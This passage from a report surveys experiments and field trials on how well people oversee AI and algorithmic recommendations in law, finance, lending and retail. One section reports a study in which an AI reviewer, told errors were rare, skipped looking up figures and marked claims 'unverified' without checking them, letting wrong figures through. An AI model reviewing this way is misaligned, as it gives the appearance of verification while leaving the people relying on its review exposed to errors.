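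The team built an assistant using GPT-4.1, now an old model. For each requirement, it searches the case file for relevant quotes and tables, discards any it cannot find in the original, and then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" with links to the evidence. Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. They had up to ten minutes per case.

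The students' average accuracy on each requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points with the assistant, and they spent 25.9% less time. The gains were largest where they would otherwise have had to search many pages for a date, a balance or an address.

| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and lawsuit filed in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
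| Balance when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average of all seven requirements | 88.4% | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Most of the improvement from the first column to the last came from the AI, which a manager could not tell without the middle column. Adding a student to the AI raised average accuracy by about one point, a difference that Worledge and colleagues did not find statistically significant. On the amount requested, the students with AI did slightly worse than the AI alone.

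The students caught most of the AI's mistakes, so they were not rubber-stamping, though they accepted some mistakes that students without AI had avoided. The AI was wrong on about 7.3 decisions in every 100. If the students corrected more than half of those and still ended with 6.3 errors per 100, they must have replaced at least two or three right recommendations with wrong answers. Some of these changes may not have been deliberate, because the website marked any requirement as satisfied if time ran out. Either way, the students lost much of the benefit of catching the AI's errors by changing correct outputs to wrong ones, as we would expect from the clerk's figures in the invoice example.

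The average also combines different kinds of mistakes. In 18 of the reviews, the collector asked for more than it was entitled to. Students alone spotted 11 of these. Students with AI spotted 17, but also rejected slightly more correct amounts. For a debtor, finding six more inflated claims is probably worth a few unnecessary queries, even though overall accuracy on this requirement barely changed.

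Even the students without AI were stricter than the court. In a sample of 92 cases, the court had rejected none on the requirements studied, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. Worledge and colleagues point out that the students worked from an explicit checklist and had more than twice as much time as court staff. The experiment didn't test these advantages separately, so it doesn't show how much a checklist and a longer review would achieve without AI.

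### Finding planted errors in budgets

The law students reviewed other people's paperwork with the AI's help, whereas managers in an experiment closer to ordinary finance work reviewed documents attributed to either an AI or a human. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 813 finance and personnel managers five documents containing seeded errors and 20 minutes to review as many as they could. Finance managers received budget reports and personnel managers received job descriptions. Everyone in each field received the same documents, but the stated author varied: an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex.

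The managers missed most of the errors. Those who thought they were checking an AI tool's work, and whose firms did not list AI agents on their organisation charts, caught about 42% of the errors on average. About 71% of the items they flagged were real errors. The managers were experienced; roughly two-thirds were directors, vice-presidents or executives, and all reviewed documents of this kind at least quarterly. The 20-minute limit probably lowered the catch rate, since managers could not find errors in documents they had no time to open.

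The experiment also tested whether managers knew how well they had done. They could ask for a second reviewer, and in one version this earned them money if they had caught less than half of the errors and cost them money otherwise. When the request was free, 98% asked for help, compared with 45% when a needless request cost money. In the same comparison group of managers checking an AI tool's work, only 58% made the right choice, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A firm that expects reviewers to escalate when they are unsure therefore depends on a judgment that these managers made poorly.

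Across the whole sample, the stated author did not significantly affect review quality. A difference appeared only among managers whose firms already list AI agents on their organisation charts. In this group, calling the author an AI employee instead of an AI tool lowered the catch rate from roughly 39% to 32% and raised requests for a second reviewer by 22 percentage points. Managers also assigned less responsibility to themselves and more to the AI. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass describes a firm whose agent is named Kevin, where people respond to an error by asking why Kevin made it.

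BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), from the consultancy where several of the researchers work, reports that managers caught 18% fewer errors when the AI was described as an employee. The figure matches the fall from 39% to 32%, but BCG's summary does not mention that it applies to a minority of the managers. In the initial survey, 23% worked at firms with AI agents on the chart. If that share held among the 813, the result is based on about 60 managers for each version of the author. Wiles and colleagues did not decide which firms put AI on their charts, and the firms that do are larger and more enthusiastic about AI. The researchers checked several such differences and none produced the same pattern, which makes the result more credible but does not rule out every other explanation.

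The extra requests for help also look less like negligence because the group that caught fewer errors became more accurate in deciding whether to ask for a second reviewer. A careful second reviewer might therefore still find some of the missed errors.

### An AI reviewer that expected few errors

A reviewer can miss an error by looking at it without noticing it or by never looking at it, and experiments on people rarely separate the two. *Counting the Bandages* (October 2026) separated them for an AI reviewer, so its results are not direct evidence about people. Each draft contained nine figures about three companies, taken from their filings with the US securities regulator. Some drafts had one seeded error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter, two swapped digits or a number belonging to another company. The software recorded every figure the reviewer looked up in the original accounts.

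In one test, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When the instructions gave the true rate, the reviewer did some checking in every review, and no errors got through. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. Based on the time values set in the instructions, the shorter reviews saved 21 minutes per draft but caused an expected loss of 135 minutes.

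A warning did little good. In another 40 reviews, the instructions again gave the rate as 3% but added that such claims were unverified. In 26 of these, the reviewer wrote that the figure was unverified and then looked up nothing. It corrected every error that its lookups exposed, so the errors that got through were all on lines it had not checked. For this reviewer, at least, a rule requiring it to look up every figure would have helped, but better judgment about what it read would not have.

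*Counting the Bandages* notes a similar pattern in an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which business consultants used GPT-4 on a problem chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and an introduction to using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. The consultants may have trusted the AI too much or thought the exercise did not deserve a long check, and the published figures don't show which. Current models are also far better than GPT-4.

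### From the laboratory to the office

Experiments are most useful for comparing groups. Wiles and colleagues gave everyone in each field the same documents, so the full-sample result is good evidence that an author label alone has little effect on most managers. Rates such as the 42% depend much more than this comparison does on how the researchers set up the task.

One reason is that participants had little money at stake. The Commission's participants earned real money, but always following the discriminatory AI would have earned a lender only about €0.43 more and an employer about €0.84 more. Participants in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), another loan-approval experiment, received an average bonus of $0.31. Chan's loans mattered a great deal to the borrowers, but a loan officer's bonus was at most $1.00. A bank employee who could lose a promotion over a bad loan might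 review applications more carefully, or might follow the AI more often, because a loss is easier to defend when the system recommended the loan.

The sessions were also short. Gaudeul and colleagues excluded hiring participants who took longer than 30 minutes and lending participants who took longer than 44. The law students stayed for four hours, including their training. No one worked with the same AI for months, so these experiments can't show whether reviewers learn where it fails or stop paying attention because it is usually right. In follow-up interviews, participants in the Commission's experiment complained that they weren't told whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been correct.

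The difference in error rates may matter most, because all five documents that the managers reviewed contained mistakes, whereas most AI-drafted documents in a well-run finance department may contain none. In the experiment, the managers flagged about 41 correct entries for every 100 real errors they flagged, so about 71% of their flags were right. Suppose errors were a tenth as common relative to correct entries, and the managers still caught the same share of errors and wrongly flagged the same share of correct entries. They would then flag about 41 correct entries for every 10 real errors, and only about 20% of their flags would be right. The prevalence effect suggests that they would also catch a smaller share of the errors. The court study is more realistic in this respect because it used real cases, with whatever defects the debt collectors had left and whatever mistakes the AI made.

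Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. In the AI reviewer test, the planted error caught most often was a figure copied from another company, so the same number appeared twice in the draft. The test was also meant to compare planted errors with natural ones, but the AI that wrote the drafts made no natural errors in 140 briefs.

Most of these experiments also leave out the knowledge of an applicant's circumstances that human reviewers are supposed to contribute. The Commission's researchers deliberately gave the professionals and the AI the same facts about each applicant, which made the comparison clean but meant that no participant had information the AI lacked. In the interviews, the professionals said their value lay in judging a person's particular situation. A loan officer who has visited a borrower's shop or heard why a payment was late may have good reason to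 override a score, but an experiment with six facts on a screen cannot measure how often that knowledge improves the decision.

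## Randomised trials in working firms

Trials inside working firms include much of what laboratory experiments leave out, such as real loans and employees who know their customers. In a randomised trial, loans, lenders or shops are assigned at random to get a new arrangement or keep the old one. If the results then differ by more than luck would explain, the new arrangement is probably the cause. Few such trials exist. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), which reports on one in US college admissions, notes that the evidence on decisions made with algorithmic help comes largely from laboratories, or from field records in which the advice was not randomly assigned.

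What a trial can measure about oversight depends on what the firm randomised. Some firms have replaced people with software. Others have given people more freedom to depart from the software's recommendation, or changed what they see before deciding. A trial that replaces people does not measure oversight, because nobody reviews the software's output, but it still measures how good the software is without a reviewer and where human judgment goes wrong.

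### Car loans without human underwriters

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) describes the largest trial, which took place at one of the ten biggest car lenders in the US. According to the researchers' 2021 slides, the lender introduced software in 2013 that could approve and price loans by itself. Each application had an equal chance of going to the software or a human underwriter. About two million applications from 4,000 dealerships were randomly assigned in this way, and about 140,000 became loans.

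The human underwriters' loans earned about $26.40 of profit for every $100 invested. The software's loans earned $2.70 more, or 10.2%. They were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a relative reduction of 6.8%. Many loans were still running when the data ended, so the researchers estimated part of the profit. The borrowers were risky. The average interest rate was near 19%, according to the online appendix, and about 32% of the loans old enough to have run their full term had defaulted. On simple, low-risk applications, which are more like an ordinary bank's business, people and software did about equally well.

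Some of the extra profit came from higher interest rates, which averaged 0.44 percentage points more on the software's loans. The underwriters also had cruder tools. They followed guidelines that sorted applicants into risk tiers and set a rate for each tier, while the software entered each applicant's details into a regression equation. No underwriter saw the software's proposed terms and decided whether to change them, so we can't tell whether a reviewer would have raised or lowered the 10.2%.

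Jansen and colleagues also found a problem with the underwriters' incentives. The lender restricted high-risk loans worth more than 125% of the car's value and charged more for them. Lenders bid against each other for loans, and an underwriter could win more by offering a good rate to a risky borrower just below the limit. The human underwriters' loans just below 125% went to riskier borrowers at lower rates. After 36 months, the software's loans in this range had a default rate 8 percentage points (38.1%) lower than the underwriters', and its profit advantage had grown from 10.2% to 27.9%. If the same underwriters had reviewed the software's decisions, they would have had the same reason to override it just below the limit, as long as the lender still judged them by the loans they won.

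### Random checks after the algorithm

Adding a person after the software's assessment is closer to oversight. *Second Opinions*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, uses records from LendingClub, a US platform that matched borrowers with investors. LendingClub randomly picked some borrowers for verification, which allowed an employee to review the algorithm's decision.

Among borrowers with identical recorded credit details, those who went through verification received significantly higher interest rates. The reviewers' changes also helped predict who would later default, even after the researchers accounted for the AI's prediction. The reviewers had apparently noticed risks that the algorithm missed.

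A higher rate also makes a loan harder to repay, which could produce the same pattern, but the paper argues that better screening explains the result. Its argument depends on matching similar borrowers in old records, so it is weaker than a trial the researchers set up themselves. The paper also doesn't report what share of bad loans the reviewers caught. Reviewers whose changes go in the right direction on average may still miss most of them.

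### A slider for trade credit

Companies that sell to other companies often deliver the goods weeks before the customer pays, which makes them lenders. Many rely on outside firms to assess their customers' credit. One such firm, Credit2B, pooled its clients' payment records with financial filings and other data. A neural network, a type of machine learning model, predicted whether each customer would pay on time. Credit2B turned the prediction into a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit limit. The average supplier on the platform had more than 7,000 customers, too many to investigate one by one.

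Costello, Down and Mehta worked with Credit2B on a trial described in *Machine + Man* (2019) and published as *Machine plus man* (2020). They randomly gave about half of 428 suppliers a slider that started at the recommended limit and let them raise or lower it. An email told them to use the slider if they had their own information about a customer. The other suppliers kept a fixed recommendation. Neither group knew it was part of an experiment.

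Suppliers without the slider could still lend more or less than the model recommended. Across the whole sample, the amount of credit differed from the recommendation by 62% on average. But many firms limited these departures or required a manager's approval, and most used the Credit2B report in their loan paperwork. Moving the slider changed the figure in the report, so an employee could depart from the model and still have the right document on file. People made the final decisions at every supplier, so the trial compared more discretion with less.

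After the slider appeared, suppliers who had it increased their departures from the model by 18% more than those who didn't. The suppliers with the slider did not lend more in total, but made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and moved credit towards customers with weaker scores. Despite this, late payments fell 13% more than in the comparison group, and their customers' credit scores from Experian, a separate company, improved by two to three points more.

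The benefit came mainly from private companies with no public accounts and no social media presence. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private companies on social media. Costello and colleagues suggest that models can now use much of the information that once gave a supplier an advantage, leaving only soft information. For example, one supplier recorded that a customer had promised to pay eventually because the supplier had given it 45 days' credit from the start.

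The slider had the opposite effect for customers that many suppliers were competing to serve. Suppliers with the slider had more late payments and lower credit scores than the comparison group. However, their total orders grew 68% more, a surprisingly large effect for such a short trial. The suppliers may have knowingly accepted slow payers to win business, but the researchers couldn't confirm this because they had no order figures for individual customers. If it is true, a firm that measured overrides only by late payments would count some profitable decisions as mistakes.

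The researchers followed payments for only two months after the slider's first month. Credit2B did not save the slider's movements, so they had to infer its use from how much each supplier lent. They also chose which groups of customers to compare without registering a plan in advance, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The slider went live in November 2018. Models have more data today, and the group of customers about whom only the supplier has useful knowledge has probably shrunk.

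### Merchants whose overrides did not count

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested employees' overrides more directly at a car parts retailer, where merchants decided what the stores should stock. Software used local car registrations, the weather and past sales to recommend removing products that sold poorly. The merchants rejected more than half of these recommendations and kept the products.

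George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products. The retailer carried out its merchants' overrides of the software in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The stores that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable than those that followed the software.

The merchants did much better with new products, where their overrides raised profit by more than 23%. The software had little sales history to work with, while the merchants talked regularly to parts suppliers. During a car's warranty period, repairs go through dealerships, which buy parts from the manufacturers. The manufacturers therefore learn early which parts are failing, and a merchant who knows someone there can ask about them.

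The overall result was negative because most car parts are not new. Suppose new products would have earned 10% of the retailer's profit without overrides. Overrides on new products would then have raised total profit by about 2.3%, while those on older products would have lowered it by about 8%. The retailer could have kept the gain and avoided the loss by accepting overrides only on new products. The 10% is only an illustration, and this conclusion holds for any share.

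This trial comes closest to measuring whether the savings from correcting errors exceed the losses from overriding good recommendations. They did for new products, but not across the whole range. The trial does not report the catch rate or the false override rate. The same 5.77% loss could have come from merchants who caught nearly every mistake but also kept thousands of products that should have been dropped, or from merchants who caught few mistakes but overrode fewer good recommendations.

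Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used a similar design for prices. In an experiment with 32,000 products in 12 countries, they blocked some of the price changes that employees proposed. To limit the risk to the business, they chose only from proposals that an algorithm expected to do worse than others. This design can test whether the algorithm is good at picking out bad overrides, but it can't measure what employees' price changes are worth in general.

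### Showing loan officers the model's reasons

The slider made it easier for people to depart from a recommendation. *The Power of Disagreement*, by Tian Lu of Arizona State University and colleagues, reports a field experiment that instead varied the information people had. Evaluators judged loan applications with the help of an algorithm, using either limited or rich information about the applicant, and with or without seeing the algorithm's reasons. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, although the size of the benefit varied across the four conditions.

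Lu explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already highly accurate, so the benefit came from a small number of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. Seeing the reasons for its outputs did not make evaluators disagree much more often, but it made their overrides more selective and more likely to improve the decision. In signal detection terms, they seem to have become better at telling right outputs from wrong ones without becoming much more willing to object.

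The most useful clue was a contradiction in the algorithm's reasons. For example, an algorithm might rate an applicant high risk while listing a long record of prompt repayment among the main factors. Evaluators were more likely to disagree with the algorithm in such cases, and more likely to be right when they did. Disagreement that came only from people and the algorithm deciding differently did not improve results, and too much disagreement made them worse. A firm therefore gains little by choosing reviewers just because they think differently from its software.

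Lu also reports that evaluators who saw the reasons rejected fewer creditworthy applicants without approving significantly more bad loans. Lu does not explain in the interview how the researchers knew which rejected applicants would have repaid.

Lu and Yingjie Zhang of Peking University tested a similar combination of information and reasons in *1 + 1 > 2?*, a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Some evaluators saw 12 facts about each applicant, such as income and payment history. Others saw these and about 60 more, including online shopping, phone use and visits to shopping centres. *Better together* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2025) gives the default rates.

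| Who made the decision | Default rate |
|---|---|
| The company before it introduced AI | 12.8% |
| People with the larger set of facts | 10.6% |
| AI with the larger set of facts | 5.2% |
| People with the larger set of facts, the AI and its reasons | 3.1% |

Adding people to the AI in the last row prevented about 21 defaults per 1,000 loans. People did not improve on the AI when they were given only more facts or only reasons. When they had both, a newly visible fact could lead an evaluator to reconsider another that they had overlooked. The AI treated online gaming as an important sign of creditworthiness, which favoured men, and the evaluators' reconsideration reduced the gap between men and women.

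Default rates can also fall because evaluators turn more people away, so a lender would need to compare approval rates before deciding that 3.1% is better than 5.2%. The two papers also share an author and have very similar designs, so they should not count as independent confirmations. Even so, their results differ sharply from those of the Commission's experiment on bankers and personnel staff, in which people saw the AI's grade for every characteristic and chose no better than at random. Lu's evaluators were doing a familiar job with a far more accurate algorithm, and the extra facts helped them check its reasons.

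### A banker between the software and the customer

A savings bank in Germany tested what happens when an employee has the final say on AI advice to customers. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) built a model to predict whether personal loans would default. The bank was considering letting customers invest in such loans. The researchers used old loans whose outcomes they knew, and the model's predictions were right 73% of the time.

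In the first stage, 27 bankers each assessed 10 loans drawn from a set of 24. They recommended whether to invest, then saw the AI's risk rating and could change their answer. They earned money for correct recommendations. Their final recommendation matched the AI's in 70% of cases, so they neither copied nor ignored it.

The bankers' final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.23). This does not prove that giving bankers the final say does no harm. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a plausible range from about 8 points worse to 2 points better. That range reflects only chance variation in which bankers took part, and a different set of 24 loans might have given a different result. This stage was also not a randomised comparison, since every banker saw the AI's rating.

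The randomisation came in the second stage, when customers visiting a branch received money to invest in ten of the loans. They made a first decision, received advice and then made a final decision. Customers were randomly assigned advice from either the AI alone or a banker working with the AI. A third group received the banker's AI-assisted advice without learning that AI was involved.

Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had taken part, particularly on riskier loans. The advice itself was no better. The AI and the bankers were each right on seven of the ten loans, and their recommendations differed on only two. Customers who thought a banker had worked alone followed the advice about as closely as those who knew about the AI. After a further online experiment, Yang and colleagues concluded that customers did so because a human adviser made them feel more comfortable,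 not because they expected the advice to be more accurate.

The customers in this trial gained by following the advice because most of it was right. If the AI and the banker had both been wrong, the same trust would have cost them money. The result also gives banks a commercial reason to keep a person in the process even if that person catches no errors. A bank that measures only how many customers accept its advice could conclude that such a check is working well.

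### Packing instructions that workers change

Workers in the warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba receive instructions from software on which box to use for an order and how to pack it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from these instructions on 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing down. According to the paper, workers sometimes did so because they had information that the software lacked and a better solution, and at other times because an instruction was complicated to carry out.

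The researchers wrote a new algorithm that took into account workers' likely departures from its instructions, and randomly assigned orders to it or to the original. Among the packages the new algorithm targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

Here the firm used overrides to improve the software, as the manufacturer in the invoice example did when it corrected its outdated approval limit. Changing the software to match what people do makes sense only if their reasons are good, or if the overrides do more harm than the change would. A bigger box wastes some cardboard and space, whereas a lender that adjusted its model to fit its underwriters' habits could automate the favourable rates just below the 125% limit.

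Overrides can also follow a pattern that has little to do with better knowledge. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on stock ordering, store managers repeatedly delayed orders that the software recommended and rushed to place orders that it did not. Software trained on these decisions would have learned to order at the wrong time, unless the managers had relevant information that the software lacked.

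### Why the results differ

Some of these trials favour the software and others favour people, partly because they made different comparisons.

| Trial | What the researchers compared | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Car loans | Software alone and people alone | Which makes more profitable loans |
| LendingClub | Borrowers with and without a human check | The effect of adding a review |
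| Trade credit | Suppliers with and without a slider | The effect of more discretion |
| Car parts | Stores that followed overrides and stores that ignored them | The net value of the overrides |
| Lu's loan experiments | Decisions with and without the algorithm's reasons | The effect of giving reviewers more to work with |
| Savings bank customers | Advice from AI and from a banker with AI | How far customers trust the advice |
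| Warehouses | Original and adjusted packing instructions | The effect of anticipating overrides |

The findings of the car-loan trial and the slider trial are therefore compatible. In the car-loan trial, software made more profitable loans than people working without it. In the slider trial, people who already had a model's recommendation did better when they had more freedom to change it. Neither trial shows what would happen if a bank's loan officers began reviewing the decisions of a good automated underwriter.

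The trials agree more closely about when overrides help. Merchants improved on the software for new products, and suppliers improved on the credit model for companies with little public information. In both cases the person had information that the software lacked. Where the software had plenty of data, the merchants reduced profits and the suppliers made no detectable difference. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in lending records, though without random assignment. Loan officers added more to profits when decisions drew on soft information, and less when the officers had conflicting incentives or more information than they could easily process.

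Incentives explain some of the remaining differences. The car-loan underwriters wanted to win bids, and the suppliers probably wanted to win orders. Both relaxed their standards where competition was strongest. This reduced the lender's profits but may have benefited the suppliers.

The evidence is mixed on whether people should take the complicated cases and leave the simple ones to software. The car-loan underwriters did worst on complex applications, where the software's performance held up. The microloan evaluators added the most when they had some 70 facts to consider, but they also had the AI's recommendation and its reasons, while the underwriters had only a set of guidelines. Human reviewers seem to add more in complex cases only when something directs their attention to the facts that matter. An unfamiliar case, such as a new product, is different from a complicated one because the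 software may have no relevant data.

Telling people to override less may not help. The car-parts merchants, for example, might have given up their profitable overrides on new products along with the rest.

These trials tested software that scores, forecasts or optimises. None tested a language model that drafts ledger entries or summarises a borrower's file, work that firms are now asking people to check. The 2025 and 2026 papers also rely on older systems. The savings bank's employees gave their advice in 2021, and the LendingClub loans date from 2007 to 2020. Today's systems can read emails and call notes as well as tables of figures, so a reviewer may be less likely to know something that the software doesn't.

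A firm could measure oversight more directly by randomising which AI decisions are reviewed. The manufacturer could have its accountant review a random half of the AI's payment proposals while the other half went ahead under the existing rules. Someone who did not know which proposals had been reviewed could then work out the right answer for a sample from each half. Comparing the errors left in the two halves would show whether the review was worth its cost. If the firm also kept the AI's original proposals, it could calculate the accountant's catch rate and false override rate.

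The admissions trial in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* suggests another test, in which every case is still reviewed. The trial covered 19,545 applications to a selective US university in 2022 and relied on the fact that two models can disagree about the same applicant. An applicant can then get a better or worse score just because of which model the university uses. If reviewers correct for this luck, the final decision should not depend on which score they saw. A lender with two equally accurate credit models could show its loan officers one score or the other at random and count how often the choice of model changed who got the loan.

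## Records of overrides in working firms

Few firms experiment on their own reviewers, but many keep a log of what the AI recommended and what the employee decided. Researchers can match these logs with later outcomes to estimate whether the employee improved the decision. The logs cover months or years of ordinary work, with real customers and real pay. However, the overrides were not assigned at random, so researchers have to work out what would have happened without them.

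### How to read an override log

The effect of an override is the result of the final decision minus the result that the AI's recommendation would have produced. Both are easy to find for a demand forecast, because customers buy about the same amount whatever the forecast, unless the shop runs out of stock. If the software forecasts 500 units, a planner raises this to 600, and customers buy 580, the planner has cut the error from 80 units to 20.

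Loans are harder, because a lender sees only the results of the loans it makes.

| | Officer approves | Officer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends approval | The lender sees whether the borrower repays, but only on the officer's terms | The lender never learns whether it turned away a good borrower |
| AI recommends denial | The lender sees whether the borrower repays a loan that the AI would not have made | The lender never learns whether the officer and the AI were both wrong |

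Employees also choose which cases to change. Loans that officers approve against the AI's advice could default more often than other loans even if the officers picked the best of the riskier-looking borrowers. Similarly, a planner whose changes usually help may not do better by changing more forecasts, because she may have changed only the ones she had news about.

### Loan officers with the final say

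Chen and colleagues analysed the log of a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small-business owners. Loan officers made all its lending decisions until 2020, and an AI system decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought people back, largely because the AI rejected so many applicants that the company struggled to grow. Regulators had capped interest rates, so the AI could no longer offset high risk by charging a high rate.

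The AI uses more than 20,000 variables, including credit registry records and personal spending data. It recommends whether to approve the loan and suggests an amount, interest rate and term, even for applicants it would deny. A loan officer then meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, and makes the final decision. The officer therefore has time, authority over the decision and a source of information that the AI lacks.

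The loan officers often overrode the AI. It had recommended denying 61% of the 18,490 loans approved in 2024 that the researchers could analyse. On average, the officers lent 161,846 yuan where the AI suggested 126,947, charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%, and gave borrowers about 25 months to repay instead of 17.

The 61% is a share of approved loans, not of all applications. Chen and colleagues had no data on the applications that officers rejected, so they couldn't calculate how often officers overrode the AI overall. The 61% also doesn't measure how many errors the officers caught. The company had brought them in to approve more loans, so approving applicants whom the AI would have denied was part of the job.

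The researchers then estimated what each loan would have earned on the AI's terms. On average, the officers' decisions lowered profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent. The median effect was almost zero and 52% of the decisions added value, but some large losses pulled the average down. Even after the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of results at each end, the worst decisions cost 27% of the amount lent, while the best gained 11%.

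### A different assumption, a different answer

In May 2026, Chen and colleagues presented a revised analysis of the same number of loans from the same year. The average effect was now a gain of 0.2% of the amount lent, and 57% of the decisions added value. The officers' own profit was still 13,153 yuan per loan, but the researchers had changed the interest rate they assumed for loans the AI would have denied.

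The earlier version used the rate the AI had suggested for each of these borrowers. Many borrowers might have refused to pay it, and a lender that followed the AI's advice would have lent the money to someone else. The new version therefore used the average rate on loans approved in the previous month. This lowered the estimated profit on the AI's terms from 13,377 to 12,109 yuan per loan, which was now below the officers' estimated profit.

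The new assumption is more realistic, but the calculation still doesn't describe what would have happened if the company had followed the AI. It scales the borrower's actual repayments to the amount the AI suggested. If the company had denied the loan, the borrower would have had nothing to repay or default on.

One of the researchers' examples shows how much the scaling can matter. The AI recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, and the lender earned 5,933 yuan. Chen and colleagues assumed that the borrower would have drawn half as much with half the limit, which gives a profit of 3,491 yuan on the AI's terms. By this calculation, the officer's decision raised profit by 2.4% of the amount lent. But the AI's limit would also have allowed the borrower to draw 100,000 yuan. If the borrower had done so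 at the AI's higher rate, the lender would have earned 6,982 yuan, and the officer's decision would have cost it about 1% of the amount lent.

In a discussion of the work by Chen and colleagues, Miao Liu of Boston College says the most troubling assumption is a different one, that any borrower who defaulted on the officer's terms would also have defaulted on the AI's. But an officer may do the most harm by approving a loan too large for a borrower who could have repaid a smaller one. The calculation counts that default under both the officer's terms and the AI's, so it misses much of the damage.

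The lender therefore can't tell from the log whether the officers raised or lowered average profit. It could find out by following the AI's recommendation in a random share of cases.

### When the officers did better or worse

The log is more informative about which conditions went with better decisions, because errors in the estimated AI profit matter less here as long as they are unrelated to the conditions. The officers also explained their decisions in written comments, which gave the researchers an unusually direct view of soft information. One officer noted that a client had a pending lawsuit but was the plaintiff. Another wrote that a client's son was willing to help pay the interest.

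The table gives estimates from the December 2025 version. The last column shows how much higher or lower the officer's contribution to profit was than on other loans, in percentage points of the amount lent.

| Condition | Share of loans | Difference in contribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Soft information** | | |
| Comment mentions family support | 7.7% | +0.86 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit | 8.3% | +0.60 |
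| Long comment | 26.9% | +0.52 |
| Comment mentions suppliers or customers | 2.4% | +0.51 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| **Personal ties and sales targets** | | |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5.0% | −1.05 |
| Interest rate no higher than the front-end employee suggested | 17.3% | −0.93 |
| Officer is behind colleagues' recent pace of approvals | 55.1% | −0.70 |
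| Approval between 4 and 5 pm on a Friday | 2.9% | −0.63 |
| **Complexity and fatigue** | | |
| Borrower has unpaid loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.39 |
| Officer has little recent experience of the industry | 21.6% | −0.68 |
| Approval in the half hour before dinner | 8.0% | −0.37 |
| Approval during the busiest hours | 25.6% | −0.24 |

The harm from sales targets resembles the harm in the car-loan trial, where underwriters relaxed their standards to win bids. The Chinese lender encouraged its officers to compete, and a large screen in their meeting room showed everyone's approvals in real time.

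These effects are small compared with the overall variation. The officers' contribution had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, and the largest effect in the table is about a fifth of that. No condition in the table, even combined with the month, the industry and the officer's identity, explained more than about 2% of the variation, so a manager could not use these conditions to identify individual bad overrides.

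Some of the measures are also hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues treated an interest rate at or below the front-end employee's suggestion as a sign of a personal connection between the two employees. But their calculation holds the borrower's repayment behaviour fixed, so a lower rate reduces the officer's contribution whatever the reason for it. They replaced this measure in the 2026 version. They kept the measure of loans from other lenders, but treated it as a sign of complexity in 2025 and of algorithm aversion in 2026, arguing that officers should have deferred to the AI in such cases. The log shows that officers did worse with these borrowers, but it does not show the reason.

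The evidence on soft information is weaker than the evidence on ties and targets. Liu points out that the sample contains only approved loans. An officer who heard something unfavourable might have rejected the application, so the comments mostly record good news that led to an approval. In one check in the 2026 version, Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers would have drawn the same amount on the AI's terms whenever the AI's limit allowed it. Under that assumption, the benefits of long comments and family support were no longer statistically significant. The harm from shared origins and from falling behind colleagues shrank but remained clear.

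### Judging officers by loan quality

In the first half of 2024, the lender judged its officers largely by how many loans they approved. From 1 July, it gave equal weight to the number of approvals and the default rate on loans approved over the previous 12 months. Chen and colleagues compared the two halves of the year.

| Condition | January–June 2024 | July–December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comment mentions family support | +0.20 | +0.79 |
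| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Officer is behind colleagues' recent pace | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has unpaid loans from other lenders | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Approval during the busiest hours | 0.00 | −0.60 |

Soft information seems to have become more useful and shared origins less harmful, as we would expect if officers began to care more about whether borrowers repaid. But falling behind colleagues did more harm than before, perhaps because the number of approvals still counted for half of the assessment. Decisions made during the busiest hours also got worse. The researchers suggest that the new policy made the work more demanding and therefore more tiring. If so, a firm that holds reviewers responsible for quality should also give them fewer cases.

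The change applied to every officer on the same day, so there was no comparison group. The company had hired its officers for the new system, and by late 2024 they had more experience with it. That experience could explain some of the improvement, but not the growing effect of fatigue.

### Whether verification counts as oversight

LendingClub verified borrowers at random, which seems to avoid the problem that people choose which cases to change. Verified borrowers paid higher rates, which *Second Opinions* attributes to human reviewers reading the same information differently and noticing risks that the algorithm had missed.

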